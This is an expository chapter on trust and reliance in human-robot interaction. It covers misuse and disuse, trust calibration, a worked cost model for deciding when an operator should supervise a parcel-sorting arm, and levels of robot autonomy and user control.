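# Managing trust and reliance in human-robot interaction through adjustable control and observability

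## Trust, reliance and the two things a designer can change

Human-robot interaction is the study and design of how people work with robots, meaning machines that sense their surroundings and physically act on them. These include robot arms, mobile robots, assistive devices and partly self-driving vehicles. In most cases, a person shares the job with the robot and must repeatedly decide whether to let it continue or step in. People err both by leaving a robot running when it is about to fail and by refusing to use one that would do the job well. Designers can influence both errors, mainly by changing how much control the user keeps and how much of the robot's state the user can see.

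### Misuse and disuse

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a driver on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free mode, in a Mustang Mach-E. In this mode the car steers and holds its speed while the driver watches the road and can take over at any moment. The car ahead swerved around a Honda that had stopped in the lane, but the Ford hit it at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software had braked or steered to avoid it. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash mainly to the Ford's driver, who had come to rely too much on the system and was probably paying attention to the navigation display.

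The opposite error is less dramatic. Lane-keeping assist uses a camera to find the lane markings and nudges the steering wheel to keep the car between them. A driver annoyed by the tugging on a winding road, or over faded markings, may switch the system off and then not have it on the highway, where it could stop the car from drifting off the road. The tugging is a large part of why drivers disable the feature, according to the University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives*.

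Parasuraman and Riley named both errors in 1997, in a review of how people use automation. Misuse is relying on a machine when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when it would do better or cost less. They attributed disuse mostly to false alarms, which designers cause by setting an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the hazard is. If a hazard occurs on one in a thousand stretches of road and the detector wrongly reports one on every hundredth safe stretch, the driver hears about ten false alarms for each real one and turns the detector off.

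Ford's engineers faced this trade-off and made the opposite choice. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, because a sign or bridge support can look like a stopped car at long range, and unnecessary braking endangers the traffic behind. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect emergency braking of that generation to react reliably in such conditions. The choice spared drivers unnecessary braking, a well-known cause of disuse, but meant the car might not stop for a stationary vehicle at highway speed. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit.

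Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for designers and managers introducing automation without due regard for its effect on human performance, which they argued encourages both misuse and disuse by users. The term is useful because blaming the driver alone overlooks designers' decisions. For example, BlueCruise let drivers go hands-free with automatic emergency braking switched off and at a cruising speed up to 20 mph over the limit.

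Design changes can also reduce disuse. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked nearly 2,400 cars that owners had brought to dealerships around Washington, D.C., and found lane departure systems switched on in 87% of them, up from 51% eight years earlier. In *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), the institute credits carmakers with largely fixing the alerts that had annoyed people.

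Not every unused robot is a case of disuse, though. MultiCare, a hospital group in Tacoma, Washington, brought in 14 Moxi delivery robots and had suspended the programme by 2025. Nurse.org reported in *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* that nurses found the robots annoying and in the way, and that administrators said the robots did not make financial sense. If the administrators were right, the staff who avoided the robots were not making a mistake.

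### Why trust and reliance come apart

Trust is only one of the things that determine what a person does. Too much of it may help explain the San Antonio driver's behavior, and too little may help explain the irritated driver's.

Robot researchers most often borrow their definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of trust across psychology, sociology and engineering. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, here the robot, will help achieve their goal in a situation where they are uncertain and could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the robot act, or following it, instead of acting oneself. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence. For example, someone notices that a robot arm has picked up nine of the last ten cups (a belief), comes to feel that it can manage cups (an attitude), decides to leave it the next one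 (an intention), and keeps their hands still (behaviour). Other factors can affect each step, especially the one from intention to behaviour.

Some researchers do not distinguish trust from reliance. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) notes that researchers still have no agreed definition of trust in robots, and quotes a common one that defines trust as a kind of reliance. Under that definition, researchers cannot ask whether a person relies on a robot they distrust, though people plainly do.

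Self-confidence is the best-studied of the other causes of reliance. In early experiments, people let the automation run when they trusted it more than themselves, and took manual control when they trusted themselves more. Lewis, Sycara and Walker (2018), in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, report that later work with more highly automated systems did not find the same pattern, so it does not hold in general. A high workload increases reliance, and busy people over-rely on automation. But an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it may still not do so, because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on takes more time or effort than it saves.

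People sometimes have no real choice about using a robot. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a soldier who sends a robot to dispose of a bomb, however confident they are in their own skill, because the alternative is to approach the bomb themselves. Employers can also require people to use a machine they distrust, and operators have been known to respond by finding creative ways to disable it. Workflow and social setting matter too. In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) considered these as well as the machine to understand how a hospital's staff dealt with a delivery robot.

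The clearest evidence of a gap between trust and reliance comes from experiments in which people obeyed robots they had already seen go wrong. Lewis and colleagues describe one in which a robot led participants to a waiting room by a roundabout route, and the experimenters then staged a fire emergency. Even participants who had rated the robot a poor guide followed it, although they could have followed the building's emergency signs instead. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) summarises another experiment, in which participants rated an erratic home robot as less reliable and less trustworthy but still did what it asked, even when that meant damaging property or giving away private information.

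These results call for caution because trust ratings did match behaviour in the evacuation researchers' earlier simulation of a similar scenario. People in a laboratory may also assume that the experimenters approve of whatever the robot asks, which would exaggerate obedience. Still, the two studies show that a low trust rating does not guarantee that a user will stop relying on the robot.

People can also rely more on a source they trust less, at least outside robotics. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but turned to the AI more, because asking a person risked embarrassment. Making the experts seem more trustworthy would not have reduced that risk.

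### Calibration, and why more trust is not the aim

Calibration gives designers a standard for judging whether trust is too high or too low. It is the match between a person's trust or reliance and what the robot can do in a given situation. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. Points above the line represent overtrust, which leads to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which leads to disuse.

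A single point on that graph does not fully describe trust, so Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) describes a user with poor resolution as one who trusts a robot equally whether it grasps successfully 60% or 90% of the time. If that user would succeed 80% of the time by hand, equal trust will mislead them in one of the two cases. (The next section explains how to decide when to rely on a robot, given the consequences of errors.) Specificity is whether a person trusts the right function at the right moment. Someone who has watched a robot pick things up reliably may assume, without evidence, that it will also hand them over safely.

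This is why raising trust across the board does not help. It makes users more likely to rely on the robot for everything, which reduces disuse on tasks the robot does well but causes misuse on tasks it does badly. Trust can also rise without any change in the robot. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a caregiving study in which one brief encounter with a soft gripper increased people's trust in robots, and they warn that makers of home robots now use expressive faces and plush surfaces to the same effect. They advise matching trust to capability instead of maximising it. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) makes the same case for technology in general.

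Overestimating a robot can lead to a collision or an injury, while underestimating it usually leaves a useful machine idle. Underestimation is harder to correct than it looks, however, because a person who avoids the robot never sees what it can do.

Researchers agree more on this aim than on how to measure it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), on explanations of AI models, notes that many researchers still ask participants for one overall trust score, although calibration is a comparison between trust and capability and changes with experience. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that experimenters measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, by counting how often users go along with the machine. Such a count records behaviour, which many other things affect, so it is weak evidence about attitude.

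### Control and observability

A designer can change control and observability, but cannot set a user's trust directly. Control is how much of the task the user keeps and how easily they can take back the rest. Observability, which many papers call transparency, is how well the user can see the robot's state, current goal and limits.

Cars offer an everyday example of control. Some partial automation switches off whenever the driver turns the wheel, while Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane. The IIHS surveyed 1,260 owners of partially automated vehicles for *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Alexandra Mueller,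 who led the study, suggests that people hesitate to intervene when they have to reactivate the system each time. Her explanation is plausible and fits Lee and See's point about effort, but the survey recorded only what owners said they would do, and people who buy different cars may differ in other ways.

The Mach-E's instrument panel illustrates observability. It shows one icon when the driver must keep hands on the wheel and another when the driver may take them off, so the driver can see at a glance which mode is on. Neither icon shows that above 65 mph the cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles.

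The Ford's driver in San Antonio had a good form of control, because the car readily accepts steering corrections, but poor observability of the limit that mattered. Control is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to use it. What a user can see also depends on where they are looking, so a warning might not have saved the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver was looking away from the road, and the car's attention monitor gave an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, restarting its count at every brief glance ahead.

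Observability also depends on control to be useful. A hospital patient may notice that a robot arm is about to let go of a cup too soon, but noticing doesn't help if the patient can't stop the arm by speaking, pressing a button or pushing it.

Lewis and colleagues judged, on the evidence available in 2018, that a robot's reliability had a large effect on trust, reliance and performance, while its transparency had a fairly small effect, mostly on trust. Transparency could still be useful, because a display that raises trust when the robot is working well and lowers it when the robot is performing poorly could prevent people from relying on it too much or too little without changing their average trust.

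### What is different about robots

These ideas come from cockpits, ships' bridges and process plants. Lee and See discuss cases such as the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers. Many of the ideas also apply to robots, but some conditions are different.

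Conventional automation carries out actions that its designers programmed for known situations. A robot in a home or on a street meets situations that nobody anticipated, so its past record predicts its next attempt less well. If it has handled fifty cups successfully, the user still has little evidence that it can handle a wet wine glass.

Aircraft and chemical plants can also kill people, but with robots the new danger is that the user often stands within the machine's reach, and contact may be part of the job, as in a handover. Bystanders who never chose to rely on the robot are within reach too.

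A robot's reliability also changes over its life. Learned control software may improve while the user's opinion remains unchanged after the first week, or parts may wear while months of uneventful use make the user more confident. Pagliarani and colleagues consider the most important case to be a user who has come to overtrust a robot after many routine handovers, and a single-session experiment cannot detect this.

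Finally, reliance on a robot is usually a matter of degree. Lee and See treated it as all-or-nothing, but acknowledged that this was a simplification. A robot can do more or less of the sensing, deciding and acting, and these levels of autonomy (covered in a later section) create more chances for confusion. For example, when a Mach-E driver presses the accelerator to go past 80 mph, the car switches from hands-free to hands-required mode, even though the driver didn't ask for the change.

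### What the experiments measure

Four measures recur in the studies that follow.

- Trust ratings come from questionnaires in which users score the robot, usually after the task.
- Workload scores record how much effort the task demanded. NASA-TLX, a common questionnaire, runs from 0 to 100, and lower is easier.
- Intervention rate is how often the user stops, corrects or overrides the robot.
- Task success is the share of attempts in which the person and the robot together reach the goal.

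Trust ratings vary in quality. Lewis and colleagues describe a widely used 12-item scale whose scores did not change when experimenters varied a system's reliability, although ratings on other scales did. The scale seems to measure a general readiness to trust machines more than trust in the specific system being tested. Questionnaires also interrupt the task, so most studies miss moment-to-moment changes in trust.

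Intervention rate avoids those problems, but it doesn't show whether users stepped in at the right times. If a robot is going to fail in 10 of 100 trials, one user might step in on exactly those 10, while another steps in on 10 trials that would have succeeded and misses every failure. Both users have the same intervention rate, and an experimenter can tell them apart only by knowing which trials were going to fail.

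## Working out when the user should rely on the robot

Before anyone can judge whether an operator steps in at the right times, they have to decide when stepping in is worthwhile. Designers can do this before they build anything, using rough estimates of how often the robot and the person succeed and how serious their mistakes would be. They can then set a target for each situation: leave the robot alone, watch it, or do the job by hand.

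### Comparing the costs

Suppose one operator oversees a robot arm that sorts parcels into chutes. The operator can leave a parcel to the arm, watch the arm and correct its mistakes, or sort the parcel by hand. Seven estimates are enough to compare these options. The values here are illustrative, and the costs are in cents per parcel.

- p is the chance that the arm sorts the parcel correctly without help. It varies with the type of parcel.
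- h is the chance that the operator sorts it correctly by hand: 0.98.
- C is the cost of a mistake that nobody catches, such as a parcel going to the wrong city: 100.
- t is the cost of the operator's work in sorting one parcel by hand: 4.
- m is the cost of watching the arm handle one parcel: 1.
- q is the chance that an operator who is supervising catches a mistake in time: 0.8.
- r is the cost of correcting a mistake the operator has caught: 4.

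The expected cost of each option is what it would cost per parcel, on average, over many parcels:

- Robot alone: (1 − p)C
- By hand: (1 − h)C + t
- Supervised: (1 − p)(1 − q)C + m + (1 − p)qr

The supervised formula adds together the mistakes the operator misses, the effort of watching, and the mistakes the operator catches and corrects. For a padded envelope, which the arm sorts correctly 95% of the time, these come to 1, 1 and 0.16, or 2.16 in total. The total is 5 for leaving the arm alone and 6 for sorting by hand, so the operator should watch. The arm does better with rigid boxes and worse with loose plastic bags, so the best option changes with the item.

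| Parcel | p | Robot alone | By hand | Supervised | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid box | 0.999 | 0.10 | 6 | 1.02 | Robot alone |
| Padded envelope | 0.95 | 5 | 6 | 2.16 | Supervised |
| Loose plastic bag | 0.70 | 30 | 6 | 7.96 | By hand |

By the same figures, misuse, such as leaving the arm alone with a bag, raises the operator's expected cost from 6 to 30, while disuse, such as sorting boxes by hand, raises it from 0.10 to 6.

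If supervision were impossible, the operator should leave the envelopes to the arm, even though the operator sorts them more accurately. Sorting by hand would save 3 cents in mistakes but cost 4 cents in work, so comparing success rates alone would give the wrong answer.

Watching the arm has a lower expected cost than leaving it alone when (1 − p)q(C − r) is greater than m, meaning that catching mistakes saves more than watching costs. With these numbers, that is true when p is below about 0.987, though sorting by hand is better still when p is below about 0.78. The estimates can therefore be fairly rough, since a designer who cannot tell whether p is 0.85 or 0.95 would choose supervision either way. The cost of a mistake can matter as much as its probability. If an uncaught mistake cost 10 instead of 100, the operator should leave the envelopes to the arm.

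Supervision is a poor default because it also depends heavily on q, and people tend to lose attention when they watch a machine that rarely fails. If q drops to 0.2, supervising the envelopes costs 5.04, slightly more than not watching at all. The Ford's driver in San Antonio was nominally supervising too. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites a finding that combinations of people and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Benefits were more likely when people could rely on the AI appropriately. Similarly, an operator sorting the plastic bags by hand does better than the operator and arm together.

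### Getting the estimates right

An average over all parcels would hide most of this. Suppose that half the parcels are boxes, 30% are envelopes and 20% are bags. The arm's overall success rate is then about 92%, and the best single policy is to supervise everything, at a cost of 2.75 per parcel. Choosing the best option for each type lowers the cost to 1.90. But the split is useful only if the operator can recognise the types. If the arm fails on parcels with an invisible slippery coating, the operator cannot act on a separate target for them.

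High values of p take many trials to establish. If the arm makes no mistakes in n trials, a designer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The arm can do without supervision only if p is above 0.987, and showing this would take about 230 boxes in a row with no mistakes and no help from the operator. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, advises evaluators to separate the robot's own competence from the team's, and the formulas likewise require separating p from q.

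The formulas also leave out the times when an operator stops the arm even though it was about to succeed. If that happens on one good attempt in ten and costs 4 cents each time, supervising the envelopes costs 2.54 cents instead of 2.16. Where a failure could injure someone, C is hard to express in cents, so a designer should set a separate limit on the chance of injury.

Perhaps the most serious omission is that the company pays for lost parcels, while the operator does the watching and lifting. An operator who gains nothing by catching mistakes has good reason to let the arm handle the bags unsupervised, even if they understand its limits well.

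### Finding out what supervision requires

The value of q depends on the design as well as the operator. An operator who cannot see the gripper will not notice that it has picked up two envelopes. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) introduced interdependence analysis, a five-step method for finding such gaps.

1. Break the task into subtasks and list what each one requires, such as sensing, recognising, deciding or moving.
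2. List the ways of dividing each subtask between someone who performs it and someone who supports them. The person and the robot can each take either role.
3. Rate the performer. Green means able to do the subtask, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means partly able but in need of help, and red means unable.
4. Rate the supporter, for whom the colours have different meanings. Red means that no help is possible, orange that help is necessary, yellow that it would improve reliability, and green that it would improve efficiency.
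5. For each kind of help worth having, write down what must be observable, predictable and directable for it to work.

A performer is predictable if the supporter can anticipate the performer's next actions well enough to plan around them. The supporter also has a form of control if the performer is directable, meaning that the supporter can change what the performer does.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the last step with an earlier robot that could avoid obstacles but could not always tell which ones it could drive through. A person could help only if they could see the obstacle, the robot reliably asked before going on, and the answer changed what the robot did. The robot's designer met all three requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

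For the parcel arm handling envelopes, the analysis might look like this:

| Subtask | Arm as performer | Operator as supporter | Observable | Predictable | Directable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the label | Yellow: misreads smudged print | Yellow: can read most smudges | The label and the arm's reading of it | The arm asks when it is unsure | The operator can enter the destination |
| Pick up one envelope | Yellow: sometimes picks up two | Yellow: can spot the second one | A side view of the gripper | The arm pauses after lifting | The operator can make it let go and retry |
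| Swing it to the chute | Green: rarely drops one | Red: cannot react in time | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |

The red rating means q is zero for dropped envelopes. No camera or warning light would change that, so the designer can reduce drops only by improving the arm. Johnson and colleagues had the same problem with a simulated humanoid robot. The operator could do little to help it balance because of a network delay of at least half a second, so the team concentrated on making its walking reliable.

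Swapping the roles can reveal help that a designer would otherwise miss. The operator should sort the plastic bags by hand, but the arm's camera could still read each label and light up the correct chute. The arm's help would rate green, because the operator can do the job alone but would work faster with it.

Each addition can affect the rest of the system, so Johnson and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis after every change. For example, a pause after each lift helps the operator check envelopes but would slow the handling of boxes, which need no checking. The researchers also warn against making everything visible, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

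Their main evidence comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid. Their team came first of 26, scoring 52 to the runner-up's 39. The victory is weak evidence for the method because nobody tested the same team without it. They also acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without it.

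Their account of one subtask is more persuasive, because they tried several designs for it. They first automated picking up a hose by recording a successful sequence of movements and replaying it. The robot could not check its own grip, and the operator could not check it during the replay, so the attempts often failed. They then let the operator preview each step, but a failure still meant stopping and recording a new sequence. The final version also let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. In the competition's five hose runs, the operator intervened in half of the 50 sequences. Eight still failed, and the operator recovered from all of them.

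The method is still in use. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies it to the screens experts use to program and supervise a humanoid.

The original analysis covers what people and robots can do, but not whether they are willing or allowed to do it. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) adds both questions. In its example of a person and a robot making fries, the robot is not allowed to hold a knife, so the person has to chop the potatoes alone. The person is unwilling to peel potatoes alone but willing to do it with the robot. For the parcel arm, a safety rule might require the operator to shut off the power before reaching in, which would make each correction more work.

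The evidence for this extension is limited to two paired interviews and a discussion among five people, two of them firefighters. Participants saw uses for it, though those who tried the first version found it overwhelming to fill in. The study did not test whether it leads to better designs.

### Whether to calibrate trust or behaviour

"Watch the envelopes" and "sort the bags by hand" are targets for behaviour, and an operator can meet them however much or little they trust the arm. Many researchers nevertheless describe their aim as calibrating trust. Israelsen and Ahmed (2017) argued in *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* that designers should calibrate behaviour instead.

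Israelsen and Ahmed's argument starts from misuse and disuse, which are behaviours that an observer can record. Trust has several components, and nobody can measure it directly. Questionnaires are an imperfect substitute, because people rate inconsistently and may act the same way while feeling different levels of trust. Israelsen and Ahmed cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust, but their behaviour did not reflect those ratings. An earlier version of the survey, Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, adds a study of pilots in which the reliability of their equipment affected the experiment's outcome but had no measurable effect on the trust they reported.

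The parcel arm example supports their conclusion about what to aim for. Suppose one operator distrusts the arm but watches every envelope because the company requires it, at a cost of 2.16. Another describes the arm's abilities accurately on a questionnaire but then looks at a phone and misses four out of five mistakes, at a cost of 5.04. A designer who measured only trust would prefer the second operator despite the higher cost.

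Designers still have reason to consider trust, because it can influence behaviour even though the two sometimes diverge. Learning from behaviour can also be slow. A failure occurs about once in a thousand boxes, so a designer would wait a long time to learn whether an operator catches failures. Asking the operator what the arm does when a label is missing could expose a misunderstanding on the first day.

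Israelsen also claims that designers can guide behaviour only by influencing trust. This seems too strong, since moving a stop button within reach makes people more likely to use it even though their opinion of the robot stays the same. It makes sense to judge a design by what users do, and to find out why they do it by asking what they believe.

### How trust carries over between tasks

Beliefs matter most when a robot starts a new task, because users have not yet seen how it behaves on that task. Xie, Bodala and colleagues studied this in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), with 400 people playing an online game about a simulated drone. In each round, players could let the drone choose where to go or give up points to choose for themselves.

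Players first saw how the drone performed in five rounds of searching for targets. They then made decisions about mapping and firefighting, for three rounds each, without seeing the results. Mapping used the same skill as searching, taking photographs in different weather, but involved no choice between safer and riskier locations. Firefighting needed a new skill but, like searching, involved a choice about risk. The researchers varied both the drone's skill and its willingness to take risks. They told half the players that another person was controlling the drone, although software made the drone's decisions in every case.

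Players who knew they were dealing with a robot applied their beliefs about the drone's skill and its willingness to take risks to new tasks separately. On a 100-point scale, their ratings of its skill changed by an average of 14 points between searching and mapping and 17 points between searching and firefighting. Their ratings of its willingness to take risks changed more for mapping (22 points) than for firefighting (16 points). Changes in overall trust did not differ significantly between the two new tasks, so a single trust score would not have shown either pattern.

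Overall trust also poorly predicted whether players would hand over control. A statistical model with their beliefs about skill and risk fitted their decisions much better than one based on trust alone. Cautious players were less willing to delegate to a drone they considered a risk-taker, while adventurous players were more willing. Players who thought they were working with another person reported more trust but did not delegate significantly more often.

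The decisions were about points in an online game, and the differences between tasks were small. The 3-point difference for skill is a reason for concern. Taking good photographs in the rain is almost no evidence that a drone can put out fires, yet players' ratings of the drone's skill changed only slightly more for firefighting than for mapping. Players may have carried over confidence that the drone's performance did not justify.

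Players also had trouble recognising a drone that was unskilled but cautious. It was judged highly skilled and cautious by 23% of those who knew it was a robot and 53% of those who thought a person was controlling it. Xie and colleagues suggest that players may have been confused because the drone preferred safer locations, where it succeeded more often. A parcel arm that handled only boxes for its first month could give its operator the same false impression, so the designer should set a separate target for bags and tell the operator about it before the first bag arrives.

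## Choosing how much control the user keeps

A person and a robot can split a job in many ways, and the parcel operator's three options (leave the arm alone, watch it, or sort by hand) are only a few of them. People tend to be more willing to use a robot when they keep some control, but this takes effort and can make the results worse. Giving the robot more of the job usually improves performance when the robot is working normally, but it can leave the user less able to cope when the robot fails.

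### Levels of autonomy

A robot's level of autonomy is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting it does without the user. The lowest level is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's motion directly, often from a distance. *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2012) divides the range into ten levels. The table applies them to a robot arm that fetches a cup.

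| Level | Sensing | Deciding | Acting | Fetching a cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual teleoperation | User | User | User | The user steers the arm all the way |
| 2. Action support | Both | User | Both | The user steers, then tells the arm to grip |
| 3. Assisted teleoperation | Both | User | Both | The user steers, and the arm swerves around a kettle |
| 4. Batch processing | Both | User | Robot | The user plans the movement, and the arm carries it out |
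| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Robot | The arm suggests several routes, and the user picks one |
| 6. Shared control with human initiative | Both | Both | Robot | The arm fetches the cup, and the user steps in if it struggles |
| 7. Shared control with robot initiative | Both | Both | Robot | The arm fetches the cup and asks for help if it struggles |
| 8. Supervisory control | Both | Robot | Robot | The user watches throughout and can override the arm |
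| 9. Executive control | Robot | Robot, once the user sets a goal | Robot | The user asks for the cup and does nothing else |
| 10. Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | The arm works out that a drink is due and brings it |

Beer and colleagues meant the levels to be approximate. Levels 5, 6 and 7 divide the work in the same way and differ only in how the user gets involved. The names of levels 6 and 7 can also mislead, because "shared control" more often means that the user and the robot steer the same motion at the same time.

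The three middle columns are more useful to a designer than the level number because each can change separately. A powered wheelchair that brakes for obstacles takes over some of the sensing and acting but none of the deciding, so its user still chooses where to go. People may care more about some columns than others. In a questionnaire that Beer and colleagues cite, older adults wanted a person rather than a robot to decide which medication they should take, but felt less strongly about who delivered it.

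A level of control also applies to a particular task and place, not to the robot as a whole. A robot vacuum cleaner cleans a flat floor by itself, but a person has to pick up the toys, empty the dust bin and clean the stairs.

Researchers often measure autonomy as the share of time a robot works without human intervention. Beer and colleagues warn that this share also depends on factors such as misuse and disuse. A nervous user who keeps taking control would make a capable robot look less autonomous than it is.

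*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, a 2024 review, criticises such scales more broadly for reducing autonomy to the amount of human involvement. People who are reluctant to deal with a robot might dislike losing control, or they might find its intelligence threatening, and researchers will favour one explanation or the other depending on what they mean by autonomy. For dividing up a task, though, the amount of human involvement is what the designer has to decide.

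### How a little control reduces disuse

People often abandon a machine after seeing it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. When the machine is a forecasting formula, researchers call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether giving people some control over the formula would reduce this aversion. Participants used nine facts about each high-school student to predict how the student had ranked on a maths test, and earned more for being accurate. They could use the formula, a statistical model, instead of their own judgement, but the researchers told them that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

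In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

In a second experiment, with 816 people, participants chose the model more often when they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. The model was chosen by 47% of those who could not change its forecasts, and by 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. Participants did not use all the control they had. Those with a limit of 10 moved the forecasts by 5 on average, and those with a limit of 2 moved them by 1.33.

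In a third experiment, the researchers assigned people a forecasting method for the first round and let them choose one for the second. In the second round, people who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who left it alone (18.2). People who adjusted it freely were off by 20.3, and those who ignored it were off by 24.5. Some of these differences may reflect who chose which method. But in the first round, when nobody had a choice, people who adjusted the model freely also did worse than those who left it alone.

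People who could adjust the model in the first round were also more willing to give up control afterwards. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model with no adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had to use its forecasts unchanged in the first. But the latter group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how inaccurate their judgement was.

A similar concession for a robot arm might be to let the user set its speed or shift its grip by a centimetre. It is unclear how well the result would carry over, because these participants were adjusting numbers on a screen for small sums of money. A robot's user also often has information that the robot does not, such as that the cup is full of hot tea. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that larger adjustments can improve accuracy when people have information that the model lacks.

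Letting people adjust a model slightly could also encourage misuse if the model is bad. The option led more people to use the model, and they benefited only because it predicted better than they did. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar effect when the forecasts came from another person and had the same average error as the model's. The share of participants who chose those forecasts rose from 21% to 41% when they could make adjustments.

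Disuse is not always the problem. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that people already rely on algorithms for web searches, travel bookings and dates. In earlier work by Dietvorst's team, most participants chose a model when they knew nothing about its performance, but lost interest after seeing it make errors. Letting users make a small adjustment therefore seems most useful when they have watched a good robot fail and are about to give up on it.

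### When people would rather not decide

Keeping control also gives the user more work. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) expected people to be happiest with a partial say in how a team divided its tasks, and least happy with no say. They set up a miniature factory in which each participant built a Lego model with a human assistant and a mobile robot. The robot could fetch kits of parts but not assemble them.

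The researchers compared three arrangements: the participant assigned all the tasks, the participant chose only their own and left the rest to the robot, or the robot assigned everything. The robot decided the order of the tasks in all three, so they differed only in who assigned the tasks.

In a study by Gombolay and colleagues, the robot was better than the participants at assigning work, and participants preferred to let it. As participants gained authority, the team worked less smoothly and participants became less keen to work with the robot again. The researchers had expected partial control over the assignments to be the most popular option, but it was not. Participants also tended to give themselves too much of the work when one of their teammates was a robot.

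This conflicts less with the forecasting experiments than it might seem to, because the tasks differ. People can adjust a forecast in a few seconds, whereas dividing up a factory's work under time limits is a hard mathematical problem that software can solve nearly optimally in seconds. People may want control when it takes little effort and lets them fix something that looks wrong, and may be glad to lose it when it is a chore they do badly.

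The participants also had little to lose by giving up control, because none of them did this kind of work for a living. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that workers might feel devalued and eventually become less productive if an algorithm assigned their tasks, a possibility that a laboratory session with Lego cannot rule out.

Users who let a robot do the scheduling can become less aware of the work without noticing. *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017) reports that participants had less situation awareness when the robot made more of the scheduling decisions. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Losing it may not matter while the robot is working well, but someone who has lost track of the work is poorly prepared to take it over.

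### Users who want to do it themselves

People who use a robot because of a disability may want control for its own sake. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (2017), Gopinath, Jain and Argall let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, customise how much help a robot arm gave them. Some chose to keep more control even though more help would have improved their performance.

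Whether steering a robot arm instead of letting it work alone counts as disuse depends on what the designer takes into account. Suppose the arm can pour a drink by itself in 40 seconds, and a user who steers it takes 70. Steering is still the better option for a user who would happily spend the extra 30 seconds to pour their own drink. A designer who counts only time would wrongly call that choice a mistake.

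The same choice would be disuse if the user steered because they wrongly believed that the arm spills drinks. A designer can tell the two cases apart by letting the user try both ways, showing them the results and asking again. If the user still prefers to steer, the designer should respect that. A sample of 17 people, most of them without injuries, is a poor basis for estimating how common such preferences are, since someone who needs the arm at every meal may get tired of steering it.

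The user's preference counts for less when other people bear the consequences. If a parcel operator sorts rigid boxes by hand because they enjoy it, the company pays for the extra work. How the user sets the arm also affects a carer who has to wait or a child within reach of the hot tea.

### What users lose when the robot does more

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Designers automate what they can, then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they do not practise, and they are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. Machines also tend to fail in unusual conditions, so an operator who is out of practice must handle the hardest cases.

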